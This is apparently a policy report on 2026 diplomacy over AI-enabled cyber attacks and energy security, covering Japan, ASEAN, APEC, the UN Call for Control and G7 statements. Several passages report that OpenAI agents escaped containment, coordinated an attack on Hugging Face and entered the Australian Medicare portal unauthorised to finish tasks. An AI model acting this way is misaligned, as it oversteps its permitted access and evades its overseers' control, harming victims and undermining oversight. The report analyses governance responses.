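Leaders have good reason to treat cyber attacks as a threat to energy security, since such attacks have already cut off both electricity and fuel. The case that AI increases this threat is strongest for attacks like the one on Colonial Pipeline. AI agents can take over office networks in tests, and a cautious company may shut down its own equipment if it loses control of its office network. Governments should prepare for this even though no AI-driven attack is known to have interrupted an energy supply. There is less evidence that AI could destroy machinery in a working plant, because the best tests included neither plant operators nor independent safety devices.

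Data centres strain power supplies with or without cyberattacks. That strain is a reason to build more power stations and power lines, but only a weak reason to discuss energy together with cybersecurity. The claim that hackers could use data centres to black out an entire grid remains unproven. An attack during a fuel shortage would be more dangerous because there would be less spare supply to make up for what was lost, but there is no documented case of a shortage turning a minor attack into a serious one.

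## Japan, ASEAN and APEC: AI cyber threats on Asia-Pacific agendas in 2026

Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi raised oil supplies and AI cyber risk at the G7 summit in June 2026. Her proposals on oil were detailed, but her remarks on AI stayed general until a wave of cyber attacks hit Japanese companies in the autumn. On 9 November she told a French-hosted meeting that the effects of such attacks cross borders. Ten days later, the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies including Japan, the United States and China, adopted a long text that does not mention cyber attacks.

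### Oil, minerals and AI at Evian

Japan imports nearly all of its oil, most of it from the Middle East, so it was highly vulnerable to the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. At the opening dinner in Evian on 15 June, Takaichi said the crisis had shown the importance of stockpiling critical supplies. She proposed that G7 countries help one another build reserves of critical minerals and coordinate them (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Working together to address major international challenges*, 2026).

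The next day she asked governments to oppose unjustified export restrictions and to work with the International Energy Agency on larger oil reserves. The ministry's *Addressing crises and ensuring stability in the Middle East* (2026) records that she also presented Powerr Asia, a Japanese initiative to make Asia's supplies of energy and other resources more resilient. News On Japan's *All of Prime Minister Takaichi's Proposals Included in G7 Statement* reported that a draft from the summit included all her proposals on energy and minerals.

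Takaichi makes no remark about AI in the ministry's records of those two meals or in its record of the session on the world economy, *Working Session on “Reviving a Balanced, Shared and Sustainable Economic Growth”* (2026). She came closest at the dinner, where she expressed concern about North Korea's theft of cryptocurrency.

The ministry's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) records that Takaichi spoke of "the serious risks posed by frontier AI" at the lunch with technology companies on 17 June, and called for cybersecurity in infrastructure "such as finance, telecommunications, and electricity". The text G7 leaders agreed that day named only finance as a possible victim, so Takaichi came closer than they did to linking AI with energy security, but the record does not show her describing an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. She named no attacker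 and proposed no specific defence, and she spent much of her time on Japanese investment in AI.

Long practice with oil reserves doesn't fully explain why Takaichi's other proposals were more specific, because the joint mineral reserves were a new idea. She could have proposed something similar for cyber defence, such as a stock of spare control equipment for G7 countries to lend each other after an attack like the one on Poland's wind and solar farms.

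### What Japan did after the October attacks

Hackers struck dozens of Japanese businesses in October, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*. Takaichi called her ministers together on 26 October and told them to bring forward two existing projects, according to the official record of the meeting, *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026). In the first, specialists would carry out simulated attacks on computer systems with the help of high-performance AI and fix the flaws they found. In the second, ministries would use AI to check their own systems, drawing on the expertise of Japan's AI Safety Institute.

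Takaichi did not blame AI for the October attacks. In that meeting she mentioned it only as a tool for defence.

A 2025 law allows Japanese authorities to enter and disable a server that an attacker is using. Takaichi listed this among the government's options once it understood an attack. She also asked for close cooperation with allies and like-minded countries to identify the attackers.

On 6 November the government discussed an emergency package, for which the cabinet had released about 10 billion yen that morning. ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reported that the package includes AI and cyber rescue teams. This time Takaichi connected AI with the attackers. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she said critical infrastructure operators should aim to report an attack within a few hours if possible, and on the same day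 at the latest, to keep up with the speed of attacks in the age of AI. She also asked ministers to consider letting the national cyber office detect suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already can for government bodies.

The reporting goal would mainly help companies that haven't been attacked yet. Intruders can spread through a network in well under an hour, so a report sent three hours later comes too late to help the first company. But if the same exploit works at other companies, the government could warn them the same evening. The goal is also more useful than the G7's request for more information sharing because anyone can check whether a report arrived on time.

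Takaichi did not say which AI models the ministries would use. If the models are American, Japan's checks depend on the kind of access that the US government cut off for 18 days in June.

### From the Hiroshima process to an AI summit

Takaichi was already treating security as one part of a broader AI policy before Mythos. In March, an official read out her message to supporters of the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary international principles that Japan launched as G7 chair in 2023. In the message, *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ*, Takaichi (2026) wrote that it was important to minimise AI's risks and gave information security as her example.

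On 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos, she and President Macron issued a joint statement on AI. According to the foreign ministry's summary, *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）* (2026), they agreed to deepen cooperation on safety and security risks from AI models, and Macron supported her plan to hold an AI summit in Japan. A separate part of the statement, on economic security, covered dual-use technology and reliable supply chains for AI.

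By the time Takaichi joined the French-hosted meeting online on 9 November, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. According to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said that advanced AI posed new security challenges "such as its use in cyberattacks and loss of control". She argued that international cooperation was essential because the effects cross borders. The Japanese records from June do not mention loss of control.

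That argument applies well to both dangers, since a Japanese regulator cannot inspect an American laboratory and Japanese police cannot arrest a hacker in another country without that country's help. However, it doesn't settle what governments should agree to. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported for a German-language site about Japan that Takaichi did not sign the meeting's declaration. If so, she may be hoping to reach a different agreement at her own summit. She wants to hold it soon, but the next summit in the existing series is already due in Geneva in June 2027.

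### Online scams at the Manila summits

The leaders of ASEAN, an association of 11 Southeast Asian countries, met in Manila from 15 to 17 November. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines opened the summit by asking them to keep working together to protect their citizens from external shocks, according to *President Marcos urges Asean unity amid global challenges* (Flores, 2026).

Fraud got more attention than any other digital danger. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration against fraudulent recruitment, including online job offers that lure people into trafficking and scam operations (Silvestre, 2026, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*). On the last day, they met the United States and adopted ten principles for governments and companies to cooperate against online scams. Marcos called the principles a major outcome (Nuval, 2026, *Adoption of anti-scam principles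 key outcome of ASEAN-US Summit*).

AI makes scams easier, for example by translating messages or imitating a relative's voice. Patching software does little to stop these scams, because the scammer usually persuades the victim to send the money. Banks can delay suspicious payments and police can raid the buildings where scammers work, but neither measure would stop an AI agent from breaking into a power company.

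These texts do not show that ASEAN ignored AI-enabled attacks. The scam agreements are only two of the more than 100 outcomes that Marcos counted from the Philippines' year as chair, according to *Marcos hails Philippines’ ASEAN chairship, highlights over 100 outcomes* (Sarabia, 2026).

It is also unclear whether the East Asia Summit addressed such attacks in 2026. The summit brings together ASEAN's members and eight other countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, and they find it difficult to agree. In 2024 it ended without its usual declaration. Russia blamed the United States and its allies, while a US official blamed Russia and China.

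### What the APEC leaders agreed in Shenzhen

APEC officials discussed AI security for months before their leaders met. In July, APEC's digital ministers adopted a statement on promoting AI in the region, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). A forum held the next day made secure development one of its priorities for cooperation, according to APEC (2026). Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, said on 17 November that members were focused on the safe deployment and responsible use of AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

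On 19 November, the leaders adopted their main text, the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (Xinhua, 2026). The Sichuan news site 川观新闻 published it in Chinese as *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望*. In its one sentence on malicious uses of AI, the leaders encourage economies to respond to potential risks, including data leaks, online fraud and the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies for malicious activities.

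| Part of the Outlook, in order | Fuel and supply chains | Digital risks |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and investment | More resilient supply chains | None |
| Connectivity | Keeping energy and other essential goods moving | More resilient communications technology |
| Innovation | None | Data leaks, online fraud and malicious misuse of AI; safe digital transactions and data protection |
| Economic growth | Energy security, strategic reserves and repairs to energy infrastructure | None |

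The sentence could equally cover an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or fake videos. The leaders did not mention frontier models, loss of control or attacks on computer systems, and they did not assign any APEC body to deal with AI misuse.

They wrote much more about energy, calling for uninterrupted and affordable supplies and encouraging economies to share experience of emergency response and managing reserves. This passage refers to AI only implicitly, as one of the digital technologies that need reliable energy and can improve energy systems. The full text does not mention that someone might use AI to attack a power supply.

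One of the energy measures would still help after such an attack. The leaders recognised the importance of promptly repairing power plants, grids, undersea cables and pipelines. A utility needs trained crews and spare parts whether a storm or a hacker caused the damage. After a hack, it would also have to remove the intruder from its network before restarting, which repairing storm damage doesn't prepare it to do.

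The leaders also adopted a separate text on technology, the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026), which is mainly about jobs and growth. Karpenko (2026), writing for the Russian news site Vesti, attributed the warning about leaks, fraud and AI misuse to this statement. The leaders may have included the warning in both texts, or Vesti may have confused the two.

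### Why fuel and fraud came first

Asian countries buy more than four-fifths of the crude oil that normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, by US government estimates. The disruption there immediately affected prices and supplies, which no AI-driven attack is known to have done. Leaders had worried about fuel for much of the year and had good reason to put it first. But they may have been wrong to leave cyber attacks out of a passage on energy security that already covered grids and pipelines.

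Scams also do damage that governments can estimate. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated losses in East and Southeast Asia at $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. That same year, the UN human rights office reported that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run scams. Nobody can give comparable figures for AI-enabled break-ins. Governments can also agree more easily on scams because the culprits are mostly criminal gangs and the victims include both American and Chinese citizens.

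Hacking is a more awkward subject because governments do it. The United States and China accuse each other of it, and both belong to APEC, as does Russia. APEC's commitments are voluntary and it works by consensus, so any of the three could have blocked a sentence that seemed aimed at it. ASEAN is not a party to these disputes, but its members are under pressure from both Washington and Beijing. On the eve of President Trump's visit to Manila, China's premier, Li Qiang, told ASEAN that it and China should be united and ward off interference, according to the Reuters report *Chinese premier lauds 'extraordinary' ties with ASEAN ahead of Trump visit* (Interaksyon, 2026).

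The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about cybersecurity, so APEC's mixed membership cannot be the whole explanation. Its purpose as an economic forum probably matters too. Its leaders had already described AI mainly as a source of growth in the APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030), adopted in 2025. They could have presented AI-enabled attacks as a threat to trade and banking without naming a culprit, as the G7 did with finance.

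### Countries with very different defences

Southeast Asian governments also differ in how well they could act on a warning about AI. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, five of ASEAN's 11 current members, in the top tier of its 2024 cybersecurity index. The index measures laws, institutions and training rather than how often attackers succeed, so a high score doesn't guarantee safety, though a low one suggests that a country would struggle to patch thousands of newly discovered flaws.

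Regional bodies already try to narrow the gap. Since 2018, Japan has supported a centre in Bangkok that trains ASEAN officials in cyber defence. Singapore hosts ASEAN's regional computer emergency response team, which opened in 2024 and lets national teams share warnings. Expanding these bodies would be quicker than creating a new one for AI, since the usual defensive advice still applies.

In October, cyber officials and ministers discussed such cooperation at Singapore International Cyber Week, an annual conference. Matt Thistlethwaite, Australia's assistant foreign minister, said there that countries must work together against increasingly sophisticated attacks and cross-border cybercrime, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* (2026). He spoke three weeks after the Medicare breach became public. A poorer country would probably not have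 discovered such a breach any sooner than Australia did, and might have had more trouble checking what the agent had done.

A country gives up much less by sharing a warning than by sharing oil, because it still has the information afterwards. But sharing warnings requires trust, because details of an unpatched flaw help an attacker as much as a defender. The United States or Japan will hesitate to send them to a group if it suspects that one member might pass them to China. Once a patch exists, there is less reason for secrecy, and a regional team could tell every member which systems to update first.

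Singapore took over the ASEAN chair for 2027 at the end of the Manila summit. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chose "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as the theme and spoke about a single market where businesses can operate more easily across borders, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). Singapore hosts both the regional response team and the annual cyber conference, so it is well placed to add AI-enabled attacks to its agenda as chair.

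## The United Nations in September 2026: calls for control and the objections

Since 2015 the United Nations has had norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Its members wrote them for governments that hack each other, so they are of little use to a country after a company's AI agent has broken into one of that country's servers. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for new international controls on frontier AI. President Trump rejected global control the next day.

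### Eleven norms written for states

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, drew up eleven voluntary norms, and that December the General Assembly called on all UN members to follow them. The most important is that governments should not intentionally damage or disable another country's critical infrastructure.

This norm applies whether a government's hackers type the commands themselves or leave the job to an AI agent. But governments never agreed to give up spying, so the norms barely cover a campaign like the one in 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to steal data.

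| Norm, in short | A government attacks with an AI agent | A company's agent breaks in on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Do not intentionally damage critical infrastructure abroad | Covered | Not covered, since no government acted and nobody intended harm |
| Do not knowingly let others use your territory for wrongful cyber acts | Covers a third country that the attack passes through | Doubtful, and only once the government knows |
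| Help a country that asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure | Covered | Probably covered |
| Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly | Applies to the flaw the agent used | Applies to the flaw the agent used |

The Medicare breach falls into most of these gaps. The US government did not order it and probably did not know about it at first, since OpenAI itself was slow to notice. The UN's 2024 cybercrime treaty has a similar gap, because it requires countries to outlaw unauthorised access only when it is intentional.

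UN members could write a new norm. They might agree, for example, that a government should make developers on its territory promptly warn any country whose systems their AI agents have entered. They could negotiate this in the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on cyber security that they agreed in July 2025 to set up in place of a series of temporary working groups. All members can take part and they decide by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia would each have to accept the wording.

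The UN also has a directory of officials whom governments can contact in a cyber emergency, and more than 100 countries have joined it. If OpenAI had told the US government about the Medicare portal instead of writing to a public inbox, American officials could have found the right person in Australia the same day. They would hardly have needed the directory for that, since Australia is a close ally, but it might be necessary for contacting officials in countries such as Moldova or Kenya.

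### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, led the initiative behind *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently been "exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They named no company or victim, but the description fits what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July.

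It also fits the Medicare breach, which was still secret. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, is among the signatories. His office had learned of the breach about two days earlier, though he may have agreed to sign before then.

The signatories treat the AI systems themselves as the danger. They do not mention hackers or hostile states, or name power grids or banks as possible victims. They mention economic strength only as something AI might improve. The Five Eyes agencies did almost the reverse in their June warning, which described adversaries who use AI and left out AI agents that act on their own.

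They made separate requests of companies, governments and the UN's members:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
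- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The request to companies is oddly worded, since a company can promise to test its models but only a government can make testing mandatory. Testing before public release would also have done little to prevent the break-ins the signatories had in mind, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare agent was internal. Evaluators would also have had to inspect the test environments. The request for shared incident reports fits the events much better, because weeks of silence made both the Medicare breach and OpenAI's earlier warning signs worse.

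The institution is the most ambitious idea and the least developed. The signatories did not say what the thresholds should be or what states would do once they convened. If one threshold had been the complete takeover of AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would both have crossed it by 1 December. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, governments would then have had about that long to protect their systems before anyone could download a similar model. A meeting could help them do this, provided it took place within weeks.

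The first 22 signatures came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders of other countries can still sign the text.

The first list of signatories did not include the United States or China, home to the developers of the strongest models. Britain, France and Japan were also missing. Of the Security Council's 15 members in 2026, only Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia had signed, and none of them has a veto. The signatories therefore could not expect the Council to adopt their requests as binding rules.

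The Commission's signature may matter more than most because EU law already requires developers, wherever they are based, to test the most capable models they sell in Europe and report serious incidents.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, considered such calls welcome but insufficient. In a statement published on 24 September 2026, he asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. He also wanted to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities and to bar companies from markets if they do not meet basic safety requirements. The 20 countries could bar these companies without American or Chinese consent, but they would lose access to the best tools for finding flaws in software, which the same companies make.

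### What leaders told the General Assembly

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, takes these figures from the UN. They show how widely leaders now worry about AI, but most of their remarks on it were not about cyber attacks.

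In his farewell address to the annual debate, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight. "The danger is technology without accountability," he said, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also asked for "responsible pacing" of AI and warned of killer robots.

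Trump told the same audience that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said he wanted to encourage the technology but that his government would monitor it closely.

Macron was the only leader in Xinhua's account of the debate to single out cybersecurity, which he listed with defence and space as a sensitive area where countries should cooperate more. He also wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit AI systems itself "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". At the same time, he said France meant to take part in the race to build frontier models.

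Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel on AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried more that the benefits would be uneven. He said that AI would deepen inequality without proper preparation, which was the closest any of these speakers came to the subject of jobs. He also announced a global AI hub to apply the technology to problems such as climate change, health and food security.

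The panel Lula mentioned is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. On the day of the Call, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their escape and the attack on Hugging Face. It can publish findings but has no power to inspect companies.

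### The Security Council meeting

France, which held the Security Council presidency in September, called a meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. The Council had discussed AI before, including in a debate a year earlier. The United Nations record of that debate shows that Britain's David Lammy expected "super-powerful AI" to flood people's lives and saw "resilience" as the only way forward.

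France had to show that AI fell within the Security Council's responsibility for international peace and security. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to get. For cyber attacks, RAND's tests with beginners support this argument. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting (2026).

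Four outside experts spoke. Press reports make it possible to separate what they said about hacking from what they said about other dangers.

| Speaker | On cyber attacks | On other dangers | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel | Agents had launched coordinated attacks on their own | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power | Licensing, a shared definition of an AI incident, one reporting system |
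| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Governments and infrastructure operators need to hear of new flaws and threats | Losing "control of the future" | Common standards, fast incident reports, secure channels for warnings |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | None reported | Biological weapons, loss of control, a risk to humanity as a whole | A ban on AI-made biological weapons, verification, common tests, notice of serious incidents |
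| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | The July attack on the company | Unequal access to powerful AI | Publishing agents' full records, more open-source AI |

Press coverage led with the warnings about humanity as a whole. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, a report for the Associated Press, began with company heads pleading with the UN to save the world. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) opened with the fear that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control. These warnings go well beyond what the known break-ins establish. The break-ins show that agents will sometimes commit what would be crimes for a person in order to finish a task, as Bengio put it in the published text of his speech, but not that an agent could keep control of anything for long against determined opposition.

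The proposals on cyber risk were more modest and practical. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents. His own company's late report of the Medicare breach, which Albanese made public the same day, had shown the need for such systems.

Delangue's idea would help investigators most. An agent's trace is the step-by-step record of what it read, how it reasoned and which commands it ran. In July, Hugging Face could see commands arriving at its servers, but only OpenAI had the traces that explained them. With the traces, a victim could tell whether an agent had gone wrong on its own or followed an attacker's hidden instructions.

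Publishing every trace in full would be a mistake, however, because it would show other attackers the flaw the agent used and any private data it accessed. Developers could give the full trace to the victim and a national cyber security agency, then publish an edited version once the victim has fixed the flaw.

Amodei hoped that all countries could support narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. An equally simple ban on cyberattacks is hard to imagine. A treaty has prohibited biological weapons since 1975, and no government openly defends having them. But many governments, including permanent members of the Security Council, hack other countries and are unlikely to give up a tool they use regularly. This may be why the cyber proposals were about tests, warnings and reports.

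The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not vote and nobody took on any obligation.

### Do attacks that cross borders need common rules?

Bengio told the Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI alone. In the Medicare case, for example, an American company's agent entered an Australian server, and Australia had no right to inspect the company and no way to learn which agent was responsible until OpenAI wrote.

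One reply is that a country can regulate a foreign company through its own market, as the EU already does and Australia is preparing to do. A developer will probably accept expensive conditions to keep selling in Germany, but it might leave a small country rather than accept them, so the countries with the least bargaining power gain the most from a common rule. A common rule would also help developers. If an agent enters servers in five countries, the company may now have to work out five definitions of an incident and five deadlines when it ought to be helping the victims.

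Common rules also bind only those who obey them, and a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model will not file an incident report. Against criminals, the usual defences matter more than anything the UN could adopt, and they do not require a treaty. A power company can patch its gateway on its own, for example. A treaty or a shared standard can improve the conduct of known developers, whose agents have caused several of the recent break-ins.

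A common reporting deadline therefore looks worthwhile even if China and the United States accept nothing else. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and the signatories of the Call all asked for some form of incident reporting, which they could provide without revealing how a model works.

### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. According to the Center on International Cooperation, he also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

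There is a reasonable argument for objecting to global control. AI models find flaws that defenders need to fix, so if a global body delayed a model by six months, hospitals and utilities would go without its help. Attackers might not have to wait, because open-weight models would continue to improve. A body with nearly 200 members would also be slow. The US government took a few days to act on the Amazon jailbreak in June, while UN members needed years to agree on eleven voluntary norms.

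But the American government accepts delay when it makes the decision. Its order in June kept defenders everywhere from using Anthropic's best models, and its voluntary programme lets officials examine new models before trusted partners get them. An independent test could run during that review without delaying the release. The dispute seems to be mostly about who decides, which is a legitimate question, rather than whether safety checks slow technology down.

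Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, answered that people will only get the full benefits of AI once proper regulation is in place. He said the technology leaders were admitting that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. He has a point about trust in cyber security, because a grid operator is more likely to let an AI tool change the grid's settings if someone other than the seller has tested it.

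The American objection to a new institution is harder to answer. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Barrot compared AI with the atom, which the world learned to regulate. The comparison is too encouraging. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima. Its inspectors count uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to make and leave traces, but a model's weights are a file that someone can copy in hours. Inspectors could perhaps watch the very large data centres where developers train new models, but they could not find every copy afterwards.

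Russia shared part of the American view. Its deputy ambassador agreed that people must stay in control of AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any international dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus. A consensus rule would let Russia block decisions in that dialogue, as its veto already does in the Security Council.

### The Chinese objection

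China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, warned the Council about governments that form "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and press others to choose sides. He accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and said all countries should be free to choose their AI technology. He repeated the argument at another Council debate on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology.

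Fu did not name any group, but his description would fit the trusted partners scheme that the G7 discussed in June, and Amodei's proposal there for a coalition that excluded China from the chip trade. The harms he described are real. In June the United States cut off even its allies, and most countries would never have been partners. A hospital in a poor country runs much of the same software as one in France, and if flaws in that software go unfixed, attackers can use the hospital's systems to reach others.

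The objection is weaker against the Call for Control, whose signatories come from Europe, Africa, Asia, North America and Oceania and include Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa. They asked for evaluation to be available in every region, and any other leader may sign.

Keeping details of unpatched flaws within a small group also makes sense, because the Western agencies that would share them regard China as one of the attackers, and China could say the same about the National Security Agency. Test methods, finished patches and accident reports can be shared more widely because they keep most of their value when everyone has them. Sharing those in a universal forum and keeping secret warnings in smaller groups would address part of Fu's complaint, although he would probably still object to the smaller groups.

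As an alternative, Fu asked countries to promote open-source models. This would suit China, whose companies make the best ones. It would also give a bank in Nairobi a tool that no foreign government could switch off, but criminals would get the same tool. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how quickly defenders can use the tool, and countries with few security specialists would be slow.

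### Too much power in a few companies

Lula complained more about companies than about countries, and Macron and Delangue partly shared his complaint. Delangue told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning the gaps between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies and countries and all the others. In cyber security, for example, Anthropic chose which organisations could search their software with Mythos first. It had to choose quickly, with no public body to tell it whether, for example, a water utility in Brazil should come before a bank in New York.

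The companies' defence is that if a model is too dangerous to give to everyone, somebody has to choose who gets it. Altman and Amodei also said that no single company or country should hold all the power of AI, and asked governments to set the standards. These requests commit the companies to little as long as governments cannot agree on standards, but they make it harder for either company to oppose independent testing later.

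The critics disagree about the remedy. Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A licence would let a regulator stop a developer with poor containment before its agents reach the internet. It would also be expensive to get, which favours the largest companies, and a regulator could hardly license an open-weight model on the condition that the developer keep control of it. Delangue wants more open models, which spread power but remove the means of control Bengio wants. His company hosts such models and would benefit from their growth.

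Macron's proposal to build the capacity to audit models avoids some of this conflict. A country needs far less money to test a model than to train one. Britain's AISI found serious weaknesses and strengths in American models without building any of its own. But auditors still need the companies' permission to test a closed model, and AISI's brief loss of early access that September showed that the US government can interfere too.

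### Xi's visit and the G20

While diplomats discussed AI in New York, China's president, Xi Jinping, was on his way to Washington for a state visit. The Center on International Cooperation lists "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among that week's developments. The deal is modest compared with common rules, but the two countries had agreed on very little about AI before. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

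An understanding about incidents could keep one country from mistaking another's AI accident for an attack. If an American developer's agent, looking for data, got into a Chinese power company's network and disrupted it, this would look like an American attack to the Chinese authorities, who might retaliate before anyone found the real cause. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of an accident that could lead to a detonation.

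But a government can only give notice of incidents it knows about. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took weeks to find the breach and was not legally required to tell the US government. Without a domestic reporting requirement, American officials might learn of such an accident from the Chinese government. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe it was an accident, and a full trace of the agent's actions would be better evidence than a diplomat's assurance.

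The G20 is the next large forum where both countries meet with other governments. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and announced three priorities at the start: less regulation, affordable and secure energy supply chains, and new technologies. Energy security and AI therefore appear together on another agenda, but as sources of growth. AI-enabled attacks were not among the priorities.

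Britain has different plans for its G20 presidency in 2027. Miliband told the Security Council that his government would make controlling AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards for safe development. Five of the G20's 19 member countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) signed the Call at its launch, as did the president of the European Commission, so Britain will have some support. But the G20 works by consensus, and the United States will still be a member. If Trump's government keeps to its September position, Britain is more likely to win agreement on a shared format for incident reports than on a single set of standards.

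## The G7 ministers' statement of October 2026 and the Paris declaration of November 2026

After the UN meetings, governments began to discuss how to test frontier models for hacking ability and warn one another about break-ins. The G7's digital ministers considered both in a statement on 20 October 2026. On 9 November, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in Paris. Neither text is legally binding, and both leave most details for later.

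### What the G7 ministers discussed

The ministers met online, with France as chair. All G7 members, including the United States, took part, as did the OECD. France then issued a chair's statement, which does not commit the other participants.

The statement covers the misuse of frontier models for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026). Loss of control was a new subject for these ministers. Their declaration of 29 May, agreed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, mentioned misuse, design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities (G7, 2026). All the ministers accepted the May text, but the October wording is France's account of a discussion, so it is weak evidence that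 the US government shares the concern about loss of control.

France wrote that G7 members need a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them. It suggested relying on existing bodies, including the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government institutes such as AISI compare their methods, and the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers describe how they manage risks. By October 2026, 31 organisations had responded to the framework, up from 19 in April 2025. Their responses are voluntary and resemble company annual reports more than incident alerts, so Australia would not have learned about an intruder in June from them.

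France also raised the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response when a serious development in frontier AI affects several fields at once. The G7 now divides this work among four groups, which bring together digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. If an AI agent used a flaw in a common remote-access product to enter a power company, a bank and an embassy on the same day, the cybersecurity agencies would know how to fix the flaw and the financial authorities would know which payments were at risk. Diplomats would be trying to find out whether another state was responsible. A high-level group would add little if it met only twice a year, so it would need to be able to bring these people together within hours.

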